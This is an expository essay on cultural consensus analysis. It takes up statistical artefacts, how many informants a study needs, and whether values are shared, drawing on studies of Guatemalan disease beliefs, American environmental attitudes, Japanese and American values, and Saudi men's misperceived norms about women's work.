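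Suppose that every pair among 23 informants had a corrected match value of 0.13, the average for hot and cold in Guatemala, and that the questionnaire was long enough for chance matches to even out. If each person's agreement with himself counts as 1, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 + 22 × 0.13 = 3.86, and all the others would be 0.87. The ratio would be 4.4, well above the customary minimum, even though these people would know only about 36% of their common answer key.

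The Guatemalan group had the same average agreement and a ratio of about 1.2. Some of that difference arises because the list had only 27 diseases. With so few, chance produces fairly large secondary patterns, and even the invented group would probably have had a ratio below 3. The 11 negative scores are therefore better evidence than the ratio that the townspeople had no common answer key. A group that shared a key, even if its members knew it poorly, should have produced only one or two negative scores.

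Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, proposed measuring fit as the improvement in predicting informants' responses when a researcher uses the answer key and competence scores instead of guessing. Shared knowledge that hardly improves these predictions would score low, whatever its eigenvalue ratio.

Even when one answer key fits well, differences between individual scores may be due only to luck. *Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (2013) points out that the model estimates unequal competences even for people who know equally much, and offers a test of whether the inequality is real. In the contagion data, the estimated competences had a standard deviation of 0.11. If all 24 informants had had a true competence of 0.82, each would have had a 91% chance of classifying a disease correctly, and luck over 27 diseases would have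 produced almost exactly the same standard deviation. The data therefore gave little reason to treat the highest scorers as the town's experts on contagion.

### When correlations mislead

Weller's 2007 guide to the method, *Cultural Consensus Theory: Applications and Frequently Asked Questions*, describes two artefacts that can reverse the apparent result. Both matter especially for questions about what people consider good or important.

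Near-unanimous agreement can look like no consensus when agreement is measured by correlation. Suppose 20 people say whether each of 20 virtues is important. Each person accepts 19 and rejects one, and no two people reject the same virtue. Any two people then agree on 18 of the 20. But a correlation measures whether two people's answers vary together, and these answers hardly vary. Whenever one person says no, the other says yes, so the correlation is slightly negative (about −0.05). The eigenvalue ratio is 1, the lowest it can be.

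The formal model's match method would avoid this result and give everyone a competence of about 0.89. But response bias could produce the same score, so these answers alone cannot show whether the informants share a view or just tend to say yes. One remedy is to add items that informants are likely to reject.

That remedy can produce the opposite artefact. Suppose people rate ten plainly good things, such as honesty, and ten plainly bad ones, such as cruelty, from one to five. Everyone gives each good thing a four or a five and each bad thing a one or a two, tossing a coin to choose between the two numbers. The average correlation between informants would be 0.9, which looks like a very strong consensus, but it would be zero for the ten good things alone. These people agree that honesty is better than cruelty, but have no common view of whether honesty matters more than courage. A researcher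 who wants to know whether people share a ranking of the good things has to analyse those ratings separately.

Neither artefact explains the Guatemalan results. The hot-cold answers were far from unanimous, with some splits of 13 to 10. The contagion list did mix diseases that everyone considered contagious with diseases that nobody did, but Romney and colleagues were testing whether people shared a belief about that division. The two-way answers do not establish that people also agreed on which of two contagious diseases spreads more easily.

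### How many informants are enough

Psychologists who apply factor analysis to tests often want hundreds of people, and one textbook cited by Romney and colleagues recommends between 300 and 1,000. Romney and colleagues argue that an anthropologist can use far fewer because the model makes strict assumptions, it suits topics on which people agree strongly, and the researcher only has to find one correct answer per item.

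Under cultural consensus theory, a researcher needs fewer informants to recover the answer key of a true-false questionnaire when their average competence is higher. To classify 95% of the items correctly with a confidence of at least 0.99, she needs 23 informants if their average competence is 0.5, 14 if it is 0.6, and nine if it is 0.7.

The numbers follow from the weighted vote. An informant with a competence of 0.5 answers 75% of true-false items correctly, so each vote multiplies the odds in favour of an answer by three. A confidence of 0.99 requires odds of 99 to 1, so an answer must lead by at least five votes. With 23 such informants, the correct answer has that lead, at least 14 votes to 9, on about 96% of items. Informants with a competence of 0.7 are right 85% of the time, so a lead of three is enough. With nine of them, the correct answer wins by at least 6 votes to 3 on about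 97% of items.

All of this assumes that the model fits. The calculation starts from the informants' average competence, which is meaningless if they share no answer key, so Weller could not have used it to work out how many people she needed to test whether the town had one. The table lists 23 informants for 95% of the items, and the same number did the hot-cold task without establishing an answer key.

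The stated confidence can be misleading even when the overall fit is excellent. Romney and colleagues report that the model classified every disease as contagious or not with a confidence above 0.9999, yet the informants split 14 to 10 on tonsillitis. If all of them had average competence, a four-vote lead would give odds of about 10,000 to 1. But the model also implies that only about two of the 24 should have got any given disease wrong, and it gives ten or more wrong answers a probability of about two in 100,000. Tonsillitis must have been harder to classify than the other diseases, or people may have had different conditions in mind. Either way, the answers on tonsillitis violate an assumption that the model needs to reach such high confidence.

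The sample sizes also do not show whom the informants represent. Nine members of one church might easily have an average competence of 0.7 on questions about family duty. The researcher could then recover their shared answers with high confidence, but those answers might be quite wrong for the rest of the town. To learn about the town, she would need to choose informants from its different neighbourhoods, occupations and religions, and she could not use a table based on competence to decide how many to interview from each.

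## Child discipline and the environment: testing values in the United States

Weller's informants in Guatemala answered factual questions, such as whether measles is contagious. Whether a father may slap his son for lying is a question about values, and a model built to measure knowledge may not be able to handle it. Romney and colleagues recognized this difficulty. They thought the lack of a place for firm dissenters was probably a good feature of their model, because people who each had an idiosyncratic view of everything would have no culture to study and could not even agree on what words mean. They wrote that researchers would need other kinds of models to describe such "preference" data.

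A few pages earlier, however, they cite a study of how appropriate people consider different ways of disciplining a child as evidence that their method works, so they cannot have thought that every judgement of right and wrong was a preference in this sense. The distinction that matters for the model is between answers people learned from a common source and answers they arrived at alone, and values can be of either sort. A liking for blue over green is probably private, but most people who think that parents should never hit a child, or that parents who never do will spoil it, got the idea from somebody. A researcher can therefore use the model to test whether a group's values have a common source, as long as she treats the existence of a single answer key as a hypothesis.

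### What competence means when the items ask what is right

An informant asked about slapping a child might report what people around him consider right, or he might give his own opinion. If he reports what others consider right, he can be mistaken, as a recent immigrant might be, and "competence" keeps its original meaning of knowledge of the group's shared answers. If he gives his own opinion, he cannot get the answer wrong, and his score measures only how close his judgements are to the group's. "Typicality" would be a better word for that, because "competence" makes an unusual opinion sound like a failing.

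Giving some informants more weight than others is also harder to justify for values than for facts. For facts, the justification resembles the reasoning about juries of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician whose work Romney and colleagues acknowledge. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and errs independently, a majority verdict is more reliable than a single juror's, and giving the more accurate jurors more votes makes it more reliable still. But this reasoning assumes that the defendant was guilty or innocent before the jury sat. A group's values do not exist apart from its members in the same way. The people who disagree are part of what the researcher set out to describe, yet the method gives their answers less weight because they disagree.

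In an extreme case, the weights can overturn a large majority. Suppose that ten members of a group of 50 follow the same strict moral teaching and each have a competence of 0.8. The other 40 have mixed views and each have a competence of 0.2, but on one item they all say "no" while the ten say "yes". The ten have a combined weight of about 22 and the 40 about 16, so the answer key has "yes", with a probability above 0.99. This might be sensible if the item were about botany and the ten were botanists, but it would be absurd as an account of what the group considers right.

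A defender of the method could reply that a careful researcher would have stopped earlier, because the average competence in this example is only 0.32, far below the level of about 0.55 that Romney and colleagues consider safe. Some low scores also come from people who misread the items or ticked boxes at random, and it is reasonable to discount those. But a researcher needs something like Boster's retest to tell a careless informant from a convinced dissenter. Without a retest, the researcher can at least publish the unweighted answers beside the weighted ones.

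### Looking for a subculture of corporal punishment

The discipline study tested a claim about a subculture, a group within a society that has its own values. In 1967 the criminologists Marvin Wolfgang and Franco Ferracuti argued that some groups have a subculture of violence, in which people take offence at slights that others would ignore and expect one another to respond with force. Other writers suggested something similar about parents who hit their children. If those parents follow a code that their neighbours share, a doctor who advises them to stop is opposing the values of a community, whereas otherwise the doctor is dealing with separate families.

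In their 1987 article *The Myth of a Sub-Culture of Corporal Punishment*, Weller, Romney and Orr asked Anglo (non-Hispanic white) and Hispanic adolescents to judge disciplinary actions, and found a single value system across both ethnic groups. Adolescents who reported physical punishment at home matched the common answer key less well than others did, but they shared no alternative among themselves.

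The lack of a shared alternative is evidence against a subculture. In a hypothetical group of 50 adolescents, 40 have a competence of 0.8 and ten have a competence of 0.3. Corrected agreement would be 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) between two members of the majority, 0.24 between a member of the majority and one of the ten, and only 0.09 between two of the ten. People who deviate in scattered ways resemble one another even less than they resemble the majority, because they share only a weak knowledge of the same answer key. If the ten had their own shared answers, they would agree with one another much more, perhaps at 0.60.

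The usual tests of fit could miss such a code. With a long questionnaire and no noise, the eigenvalue ratio for the 50 adolescents would be almost 30 if the ten deviated in unrelated ways, and about 5 if they shared their own code. But 5 is still well above the customary minimum of 3, and nobody would have a negative score on the first factor, so the group would still pass. To rule out a second code, a researcher has to check how far the low scorers agree with one another.

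Consensus analysis can also find groups with different values within one country. In *Cultural Consensus Analysis as a Tool for Clinic Improvements*, Smith, Morris and colleagues studied recurring problems in medical clinics caused by unexpected differences in values between patients, teaching staff and doctors in training. Using a questionnaire built from ethnographic work and focus groups, they identified distinct groups with six important value differences between them.

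Romney and colleagues valued the discipline study for showing that how closely an adolescent's judgements corresponded to the shared values predicted whether the family used corporal punishment. The correspondence scores were therefore related to something besides the answers used to calculate them, which supports reading them as a measure of distance from the group's values. This does not show that the low scorers knew those values less well, since a boy whose parents hit him may have come to regard that as normal while knowing that his classmates would not.

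The informants were adolescents, and their parents may have had a different answer key. The Society Pages, a sociology website, reports that 94% of American adults approved of spanking a child in 1968 and 70% did in 2012. That is still a large majority, but adults who would spank a five-year-old may not think it right to hit a teenager. The same article describes a study of 20,000 kindergartners and their parents, in which 79% of white, 80% of Hispanic, 89% of black and 73% of Asian parents spanked their children. The nearly equal white and Hispanic rates fit well with a value system shared by those two groups, though they measure what parents do, not what they think is right. The word "myth" in the paper's title is too broad, because evidence from Anglo and Hispanic adolescents cannot rule out a separate code in other groups.

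### From Earth First! to the sawmills

In the early 1990s, Boster and colleagues Willett Kempton and Jennifer Hartley applied similar reasoning to a much more public dispute over the environment. "We wanted to move out of the rain forest," Boster told the Los Angeles Times for *Who's Environmentalist?*, an article about their book *Environmental Values in American Culture* (1995). They wanted to study their own society with the methods they would have used in Peru.

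The researchers began with long, loosely structured interviews, 43 of which were usable. Twenty of the informants were ordinary residents of New Jersey and Maine, and the rest were environmental activists, coal industry workers, congressional staff and automotive engineers. The researchers used the transcripts to write a questionnaire of more than 140 statements, with six possible responses from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They then chose five groups that they expected to disagree with one another, and gave the questionnaire to about 140 people from those groups. The groups included members of Earth First!, a radical environmental group, and the Sierra Club, a moderate one. They also included dry cleaners, who had had to buy expensive filters because of clean-air laws, and sawmill workers who had lost their jobs, many of whom blamed environmentalists.

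*Claims-making as Social Science*, Greider's (1995) hostile review of the book, gives the details of recruitment. It also gives approximate results for one of the more extreme statements, that if human activities must make some species extinct, it should be the human species.

| Group | How the researchers found them | Completed questionnaires | Agreed that it should be humans |
|---|---|---|---|
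| Earth First! | At meetings in Vermont and Wisconsin | 31 | about 80% |
| Sierra Club | Random draw of 40 members in Orange County, California | 28 | about 20% |
| General public | On a commuter train, at front doors and on a beach in California | 25 | about 20% |
| Dry cleaners | Los Angeles area; 80 had agreed to take part | 30 | about 33% |
| Sawmill workers | Retraining classes in Oregon; 48 took a questionnaire | 27 | about 8% |

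The groups were much closer on most of the basic values. All the Earth First! members and 96% of the sawmill workers, which must mean all but one, said they had a moral duty to leave the earth in as good a state as they had found it, or better. The Los Angeles Times also reports that most people agreed that it is wrong to abuse the natural world because God created it, and that "we have to protect the environment for our children", even if that meant a lower standard of living today. Boster was struck that people without children talked about children and people who did not go to church talked about God.

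Kempton and his colleagues concluded from a factor analysis of the respondents that there was a single belief system, with about half of the beliefs and values shared and substantial variation among individuals. The sociologist Lester Milbrath and others had held that environmentalists were developing a new view of the world opposed to the dominant one, which would require two answer keys rather than one. The researchers argued that the people who departed from the shared system had no coherent alternative in common, as Weller, Romney and Orr had argued about the adolescents. Proctor reports in *Environmental Values and Popular Conflict over Environmental Management* that members of the environmental groups agreed with one another most strongly, but support for environmental values was fairly strong in all five groups.

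### Whether the questionnaire created the agreement

Greider considered the research so biased that he called the book a tract. His strongest objection is to the sampling, because seven people on a train and eight on a beach cannot support the book's repeated generalisations about "Americans". Many of the people approached also dropped out, including 50 of the 80 dry cleaners and 21 of the 48 sawmill workers. Those most hostile to environmentalists may have been the most likely to throw the questionnaire away. Kempton conceded that, with more time and money, he would have preferred a proper national sample.

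The researchers chose groups they expected to disagree, so a view that laid-off sawmill workers share with Earth First! members is likely to be common among the people in between. National polls also found widespread sympathy for environmentalism. In a Wall Street Journal poll of August 1991, described in The American Prospect's *Great Environmental Awakening* (1992), eight in ten Americans called themselves environmentalists, and half of those called themselves strong ones. A Gallup poll of 1,004 adults for the thirtieth Earth Day, in 2000, again found wide agreement with the movement's goals. These polls make broad support credible, but they don't test whether the country has one answer key, because the share of people who agree with each statement doesn't show whether the same people tend to disagree with the majority on many statements.

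Greider also objects that the researchers removed variation before they looked for consensus. They rescaled each person's responses to have the same average and spread, so that people who agreed with everything or always chose extreme responses would not distort the results. If the factor analysis started from correlations between people, as the informal model does, the rescaling made no difference, because correlations are unaffected by differences in average and spread. In that case, the loss of information that worries Greider comes from the informal model itself.

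A more serious problem is that many statements combined several claims. One was that the environment may have suffered abuse but has tremendous powers of recovery, that the radical measures being taken to protect it are unnecessary, and that they will do too much economic harm. A sawmill worker could accept the last claim and doubt the first. The researchers combined claims on purpose, to see how many people would accept a whole argument. They acknowledged that they could not tell which part a person agreed with, which makes such statements poor evidence about any single value.

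The mixture of statements could also have produced some of the consensus. The questionnaire included a moral duty that almost everyone accepts and a proposal about human extinction that four of the five groups mostly rejected. As with the list that combined honesty and cruelty, this contrast raises the correlations between people's answers. Analyzing only the statements that divided opinion would show how much evidence for a single belief system remains.

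Greider's complaint about the interviews is weaker. The interviewers briefed informants on the science of global warming, and he likens this to leading a witness. But the interviewers gave the briefing after asking what informants already believed and before asking about policies that made no sense without it. The briefing was not part of the later questionnaire, so it could have affected the factor analysis only through the statements that the researchers drew from the interview transcripts.

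### How people can share a value and fight over a forest

Environmental politics is bitter, even if nearly everyone shares environmental values, partly because people can agree that something is important without agreeing on how important it is. The Congressional Institute's *Environmental Values* (1996), a study of public opinion, found that nearly all Americans considered themselves environmentalists to some degree, but only about 2% named the environment as the nation's most important problem. Two people who strongly agree that forests and jobs both matter may not discover that they disagree about which matters more until a law protects one at the expense of the other.

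Proctor studied such a case, the dispute over logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest. In 1990 the US government listed the northern spotted owl, which nests in these forests, as a threatened species. A court then halted timber sales on Forest Service land until the government produced an adequate plan to protect the forests' wildlife. The Clinton administration's preferred plan, Option 9, set aside about 7.4 million acres of old forest. The government asked for comments and received about 102,000 letters. About 90% were form letters, nearly all of them from the environmental side. Proctor analysed a sample of the personal letters, about 120 from people who wanted more protection than Option 9 offered and about 40 from people who wanted less.

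| Share of letters in which the writer | Wanted less protection | Wanted more protection |
|---|---|---|
| Put the economy ahead of the environment | 55% | 1% |
| Put the environment ahead of the economy | 3% | 28% |
| Gave the two equal weight | 0% | 3% |
| Described human effects on forests as negative | 0% | 59% |
| Described human effects on forests as positive | 29% | 0% |
| Said timber communities should count most | 68% | 5% |

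In an earlier opinion survey that Proctor cites, nearly half of respondents preferred to give the environment and the economy equal weight. Almost nobody did so in the letters. Proctor concludes that many people support balance in theory, but that polarities emerge in practice.

The letters also suggest that the quarrel was only partly about values. Some of those who wanted less protection wrote that old forest was plentiful and recovered well, while many of their opponents wrote that it was scarce and that people were damaging it. No writer in the sample argued that logging harms forests but jobs matter more. People who share a value can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about the facts, although some writers may have chosen their facts to suit their conclusions. Both sides argued mostly from consequences for people, but one side wrote about mill towns and the other about all Americans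 and future generations.

This evidence does not quite prove that the agreement found in surveys disappears when people face a concrete choice. People who write to the government about a forest plan are not typical, and those content with a compromise have little reason to write. Only 6% of the comments that stated a preference called Option 9 acceptable, but the people who had told pollsters they wanted balance may still have wanted it and not written. Proctor notes that such letters aim to persuade officials, which may explain why so few environmentalists wrote that forests have a value of their own.

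Most people who answered the questionnaire by Kempton and his colleagues accepted the statement about protecting the environment for the sake of children, even though it mentioned a lower standard of living. But the statement did not specify how large the sacrifice would be, and everyone would share it, whereas particular people lost their jobs because the owl was protected. Proctor expects public consultation to bring conflict because a decision benefits some people and harms others. The book suggests that Americans might be willing to make significant sacrifices, but agreement with a statement about an unspecified sacrifice is not enough to support that.

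Asking people to choose between statements makes it harder for them to agree with everything. In late 2014, interviewers for the AP-NORC Center's *Public Opinion and the Environment* (2020) asked 1,576 American adults which of two statements came closer to their own views, even if neither was exactly right. Half of the respondents heard the options in reverse order, which guards against a habit of picking the first. The survey's organisers divided Americans into nine types. This is compatible with the finding of a single belief system, because a survey designed to sort people tends to emphasise their differences, just as a search for consensus emphasises what they have in common.

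A fairer test would give the same people two sets of items. One set would state general values, and the other would describe choices that impose a stated loss on a named group, such as closing a mill that employs 200 people to protect a certain area of forest. The researcher would analyse the two sets separately. A sawmill worker and a member of Earth First! might share an answer key for the first set but not for the second.

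## American, Japanese and Vietnamese values: what people hold and what their society upholds

Kempton and his colleagues asked Americans for their own opinions about the environment and found common ground between groups in conflict. Surveys that compare countries tend to produce a similar result. People in different countries give much the same answers when asked how important various things are to them personally. This is awkward for anthropologists, whose ethnographies describe peoples with very different values.

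D'Andrade (2008) encountered this puzzle in his own data. He gave American, Vietnamese-American and Japanese respondents a list of 328 things a person might value, such as "having peace and quiet" and "being one of the elite". They rated how important each was to them, in their native language, on a five-step scale from "not at all" to "extremely". D'Andrade then used principal components analysis, a method similar to factor analysis, to find groups of items that the same people tended to rate high or low.

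Ratings from all three groups varied along nearly the same three dimensions. One ran from individualism (adventure, sexual freedom) to collectivism (preserving the family name, defending one's country), another from altruism (protecting minority rights) to self-interest (great wealth), and the last from industry (self-discipline) to leisure (watching TV). Together they accounted for only a little over 10% of the variation.

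The average ratings were almost identical too, although two countries could share these dimensions and still score at opposite ends of them. The Japanese scored only slightly higher than the Americans on collectivism. D'Andrade had expected a much larger gap, because Ruth Benedict, Chie Nakane, Ronald Dore and other ethnographers had described Japanese firms, schools and university departments as cohesive groups with strong control over their members. The Vietnamese results were less surprising, because those respondents were living in the United States.

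### How small the differences are

Much larger surveys have had similar results. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, report that people nearly everywhere rank honesty and other ways of treating people well near the top of their values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, analysed three datasets that measured values in different ways, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement between countries about which values matter most.

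In *Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture*, Ng, Woo and colleagues (2016) found that language group accounted for between 7% and 17% of the variation in personal values among 144,857 workers. Suppose that 10% of the variation in a value lies between groups and that scores follow a normal distribution. If two groups are picked at random, a random member of the higher-scoring group will outscore a random member of the other only about 60% of the time.

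Comparisons of Japan and the United States give similar results. *The different and the same* reports that Japanese college students rated communal values somewhat higher and individualistic values somewhat lower than American students did, as the ethnographers would have predicted, but that the two groups' priorities were largely alike. In *The balance of intrapersonal, interpersonal, and extra-personal values*, a survey of about 10,000 people, country had almost no connection with which of three kinds of value respondents chose (0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1). Such broad categories could hide substantial differences between the countries.

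D'Andrade thought people might hold the same abstract value but disagree about what counts as an instance of it. Americans on both sides of the abortion dispute value life, but one side considers abortion the destruction of a life, while the other does not count the fetus as a person and worries about the lives of the mother and child. Each side accuses the other of lacking good values. D'Andrade suspected most large differences between cultures were of this kind.

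The evidence for that is mixed. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* describes research in which people gave their own examples of values. In most cases the examples varied more within countries than between them, and people could usually match examples from another country to the right value. This fits the abortion dispute, which divides a single country, better than it fits a contrast between Japan and the United States. D'Andrade did not think differences of interpretation explained his Japanese results.

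Respondents may also judge themselves against the people around them. A Japanese employee who gives up most evenings to her colleagues might rate her loyalty as moderate because everyone she knows gives up more. If so, the survey would understate the difference between the countries. Or the ethnographers may have exaggerated. D'Andrade took a different view, which allowed both the ethnographers and the surveys to be right.

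### Values built into roles

D'Andrade argued that people live in two worlds of value. A personal value is what an individual says is important or right for them. An institutionalised value is one that a society builds into its roles, rules and practices, whatever its members privately prefer. His test for an institutionalised value is whether norms reward or punish people according to it. For example, doctors are supposed to care about helping patients and not only about money. Colleagues will disapprove of a doctor who neglects patients for profit, and the doctor may lose the licence to practise, even if many doctors privately care most about money.

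On this account, the surveys measured personal values, while the ethnographers in Japan had observed offices and schools, where institutionalised values operate. People's personal values can differ from the values their institutions uphold. Suppose an employee in Osaka would rather be at home but stays late because anyone who leaves before the boss loses the chance of promotion. She would rate group loyalty low on D'Andrade's questionnaire, but an ethnographer in her office would write that the firm demands it.

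Her beliefs about her colleagues are another separate matter. She may think they stay because they are devoted to the firm, when most are as keen to leave as she is. A perceived norm is what a person believes others in the group value or expect, and that belief can be false.

To find out which values Americans build into roles, D'Andrade asked undergraduates how important each of 43 values was for 12 roles, including mother, friend, employee and doctor, and also for themselves and for a "typical American". Twenty students rated each role, with an average reliability of 0.97. If D'Andrade calculated this across the 20 raters, pairs of raters correlated at about 0.6 on average, twice the level that Romney and colleagues considered safe for assuming a single answer key.

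The American students thought that some values, such as honesty, responsibility and hard work, mattered in every role. The importance of seventeen other values depended on the role. The students associated collectivism and altruism with being a parent or child, individualism and altruism with being a friend or lover, and self-interest with being in business. The ratings describe the roles as the students understand them, so a student who considers it important for an employee to be well organised may be untidy and content to remain so.

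These ratings show that people can agree closely about what a role requires. They don't yet explain the Japanese puzzle, which would require evidence that collectivism matters much more in Japanese roles than in the same American ones.

The students also may not always have been reporting institutionalised values. They associated the role of doctor with self-interest and individualism, although D'Andrade's own example of an institutionalised value was that doctors must put patients before money. They may have been describing what they thought doctors were actually like. They also rated the typical American as self-interested, but placed themselves near the middle. If the students were fairly typical Americans, their rating of the typical American was a mistaken perceived norm.

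### The mistake, and what D'Andrade put in its place

In a chapter published in 2018, D'Andrade wrote that he had made a tactical error at the start of the study by treating values mainly as a feature of personality, and so had confused the values of individuals with those of cultures. He had asked about the wrong kind of value, so more respondents or better translations would not have helped.

In the chapter, D'Andrade describes a norm as a collective mental state, an agreement that certain people should do something in a certain way. Everyone in the group knows about the agreement and knows that everyone else knows about it. A basketball team, for example, can play only because its members jointly understand the game and its rules. He compares this shared understanding to the rigidity of an iron bar, which comes from how its atoms interact, although no single atom is rigid.

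Some social theorists hold that there are only interacting individuals and no collective states. D'Andrade replied that nobody can explain norms without collective states. The dispute has limited importance for research because both sides can agree to measure what each person values, what each person believes others value, and what happens to people who do not comply with norms.

A more practical difficulty with D'Andrade's definition is that people can all follow a rule without agreeing with it, if each expects the others to enforce it. If those expectations are false, the group has a widespread belief about a norm, but not the shared knowledge he describes.

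He also gave up the idea that a modern society has one set of institutionalised values, and instead divided it into what he called lifeworlds, each with its own values, norms, practices and penalties. The families of Wall Street bond traders in the 1980s expected love and care, while the trading floor rewarded huge bets and ruthless competition. Michael Lewis, who worked on one such floor, had to sell bonds without telling the buyers how bad they were, and he left with some lasting guilt. An ethnographer asking what bond traders value would need to specify whether they meant at work or at home. By contrast, the anthropologist Allen Johnson thought the Matsigenka of the Amazon basin, who have no chiefs, might have only one significant lifeworld, the family.

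### Asking about oneself and asking about others

The wording of a question determines which kind of value a survey measures. Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026), in *On being better than average in values*, gave 993 adults in the United States, China and Malaysia 57 short descriptions of people with different values. Respondents rated how similar each person described was to themselves and, separately, to "most others", on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers combined the ratings into scores for ten broad values, seven of which appear here.

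| Average rating | US, self | US, others | China, self | China, others | Malaysia, self | Malaysia, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (caring for people close to one) | 5.06 | 4.54 | 4.52 | 4.30 | 4.81 | 4.80 |
| Self-direction (thinking and acting independently) | 4.96 | 4.64 | 4.64 | 4.23 | 4.52 | 4.66 |
| Security | 4.93 | 4.77 | 4.76 | 4.75 | 4.95 | 5.00 |
| Pleasure | 4.55 | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.38 | 4.21 | 4.59 |
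| Conformity | 4.34 | 4.04 | 4.34 | 4.08 | 4.71 | 4.53 |
| Achievement | 4.23 | 4.59 | 4.07 | 4.22 | 4.58 | 4.81 |
| Power | 2.99 | 4.07 | 3.45 | 4.03 | 3.30 | 4.19 |

Americans ranked benevolence first for themselves but thought it ranked fifth for most others. They ranked pleasure fifth for themselves and second for most others. In all three countries, people rated power lowest for themselves and thought it mattered considerably more to other people. Americans' ratings of power for themselves and for others differed by 1.08 points, about twice the largest difference between any two of the countries in how people rated themselves on any value.

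Across all ten values, Americans' average ratings of their own values correlate at 0.95 with Chinese respondents' ratings of theirs, but at only 0.56 with Americans' ratings of what most others value. Part of the similarity between countries comes from power, which everyone rated low. Without it, the correlation with the Chinese ratings is still 0.91, but the correlation with the Malaysian ratings drops from 0.87 to 0.50. Averages don't test for consensus, but if each set of ratings did fit a single answer key, the American key for "what do you value?" would be closer to the Chinese key for the same question than to the American key for "what do most people value?"

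If the respondents resembled the people they had in mind, and everyone answered accurately, the two averages in each country would have been the same. Elster and colleagues attribute the gap to a general tendency to think oneself better than average. In a second American study, they waited ten weeks before asking about others and the gap remained, so it does not depend on people comparing the two sets of answers as they give them. The respondents may have flattered themselves, misjudged other people, or both.

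The answer also depends on which other people the question is about. *Roles of values in the risk factors of passive suicide ideation* reports how closely young adults thought their own values matched those of people around them. Americans gave an average score of 5.47 for their friends and 3.88 for their country. The Japanese scores were much closer together, at 4.62 and 4.39.

### What Saudi men thought other men thought

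False beliefs about other people's values can affect what people do. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to a hotel in Riyadh in October 2017, in groups of about 30. The men in each group came from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the others. Saudi husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. The law required a male guardian's permission until 2011, and many employers still asked for it afterwards.

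The men answered anonymously on their phones, and 87% agreed that women should be allowed to hold jobs outside the home. They then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a $20 prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

Some men might have agreed only because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a national online survey of about 1,500 married men. When asked directly, 82% agreed. Other respondents saw a list of opinions and reported only how many they held. The list included the statement about women's work for some of them but not for others, so the difference between the two groups' average counts shows what share agreed without revealing any one man's answer. This method gave 80%. The opinion was not new, since 77% of Saudi men had supported women's work in a separate survey from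 2010 and 2011.

Back in the hotel, the researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the men how many in their session had actually agreed. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. The researchers reached most of the men by telephone three to five months later.

| | Not told the true number | Told the true number |
|---|---|---|
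| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since had an interview for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife currently worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 44% | 57% |

The difference in employment could easily be due to chance, but the others are unlikely to be. The researchers had assigned the information at random, so it probably caused the change. Sign-ups rose from 21% to 34% among men who had not overestimated the support in the room and did not rise among those who had, as one would expect if the information worked by correcting low guesses. However, the two effects were not statistically significantly different.

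The husbands might have exaggerated their wives' efforts on the telephone. A further experiment used company records instead. A Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a one-day job making calls from home and a better-paid one interviewing people in malls. It told some of them about the 82% support in the national survey. The share who turned up for the mall job was 15% among women who were not told and 11 percentage points higher among those who were.

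Bursztyn and colleagues call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most people privately hold an opinion but wrongly believe that most others hold the opposite one. Their figures from the hotel do not quite fit that definition, because the median guess was 67%. Most men knew that a majority of the room supported women's work and only underestimated its size. The later guesses about neighbours fit better, since the men who had not learned the true number put support at 44% on average. But these guesses were about a wider group, and the researchers offered no prize for accuracy.

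A man can believe that women should be allowed to take jobs and still prefer that his own wife stay at home, so the 87% doesn't show that nearly all these men wanted their wives to work. Even among those who learned the true number, two-thirds took the gift card. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at a university in Riyadh, largely confirms that people underestimate support for women's employment, but the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family.

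In this case the three kinds of value differed. Most men personally favoured letting women work but underestimated the support for it, and the custom of guardianship gave husbands control whatever their own views. A value can therefore shape life in a society even if most people don't hold it. Bursztyn and colleagues give two other examples. In 1968, most white Americans substantially overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. In the last years of the Soviet Union, many people opposed the regime but believed that others supported it. D'Andrade names support for the Communist Party as the dominant value of Soviet society, one that was supposed to come before family and business.

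A value probably lasts only if some people hold it sincerely or at least gain from enforcing it. D'Andrade thought that people must feel a norm as their own to some degree before they experience it as something they should do, and he remarked that many more Americans know about civil liberties than care about them. How much sincere support a value needs probably depends on what else sustains it. If people uphold it mainly because they are mistaken about what their neighbours think, one accurate figure for their neighbours' views can weaken it. But a doctor who learned that most colleagues privately cared more about money than about patients would still have to answer to the licensing board.

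### Living up to a shared standard in Brazil

A group's standard may also matter to people who fail to meet it. In 1996 the anthropologist William Dressler introduced cultural consonance, a measure of how closely people's lives match the model their group shares. Dressler (2020) explains in *Cultural Consensus and Cultural Consonance* that this measure connects what people know to what they do. A woman might know well what her neighbours consider a good life, and so have high cultural competence, but lack the money to live that way.

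For *A Longitudinal Study of Cultural Consonance, Personal Agency, and Psychological Distress*, Dressler, Balieiro and dos Santos (2024) measured cultural consonance in Ribeirão Preto, a Brazilian city of about 700,000 people. They first asked residents to list items that belong to areas of life such as family, social support and lifestyle. Other residents rated or ranked the items by importance, and consensus analysis showed enough agreement for one answer key in each area. The same keys applied in four neighbourhoods, from a former squatter settlement to a gated community. When the researchers repeated most of this work ten years later, the new keys for three areas correlated with the old ones above 0.90, and the key for social support correlated at 0.84.

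They then asked people about their own lives, for example whether they owned the goods marked as important in the key and saw their families as close and supportive. People in the four neighbourhoods agreed about what to aim for but differed widely in how far they had achieved it. Among 477 residents, those with higher consonance reported less depression and stress. The researchers interviewed 64 of them again an average of four years later, and people whose consonance had risen tended to report less distress than before.

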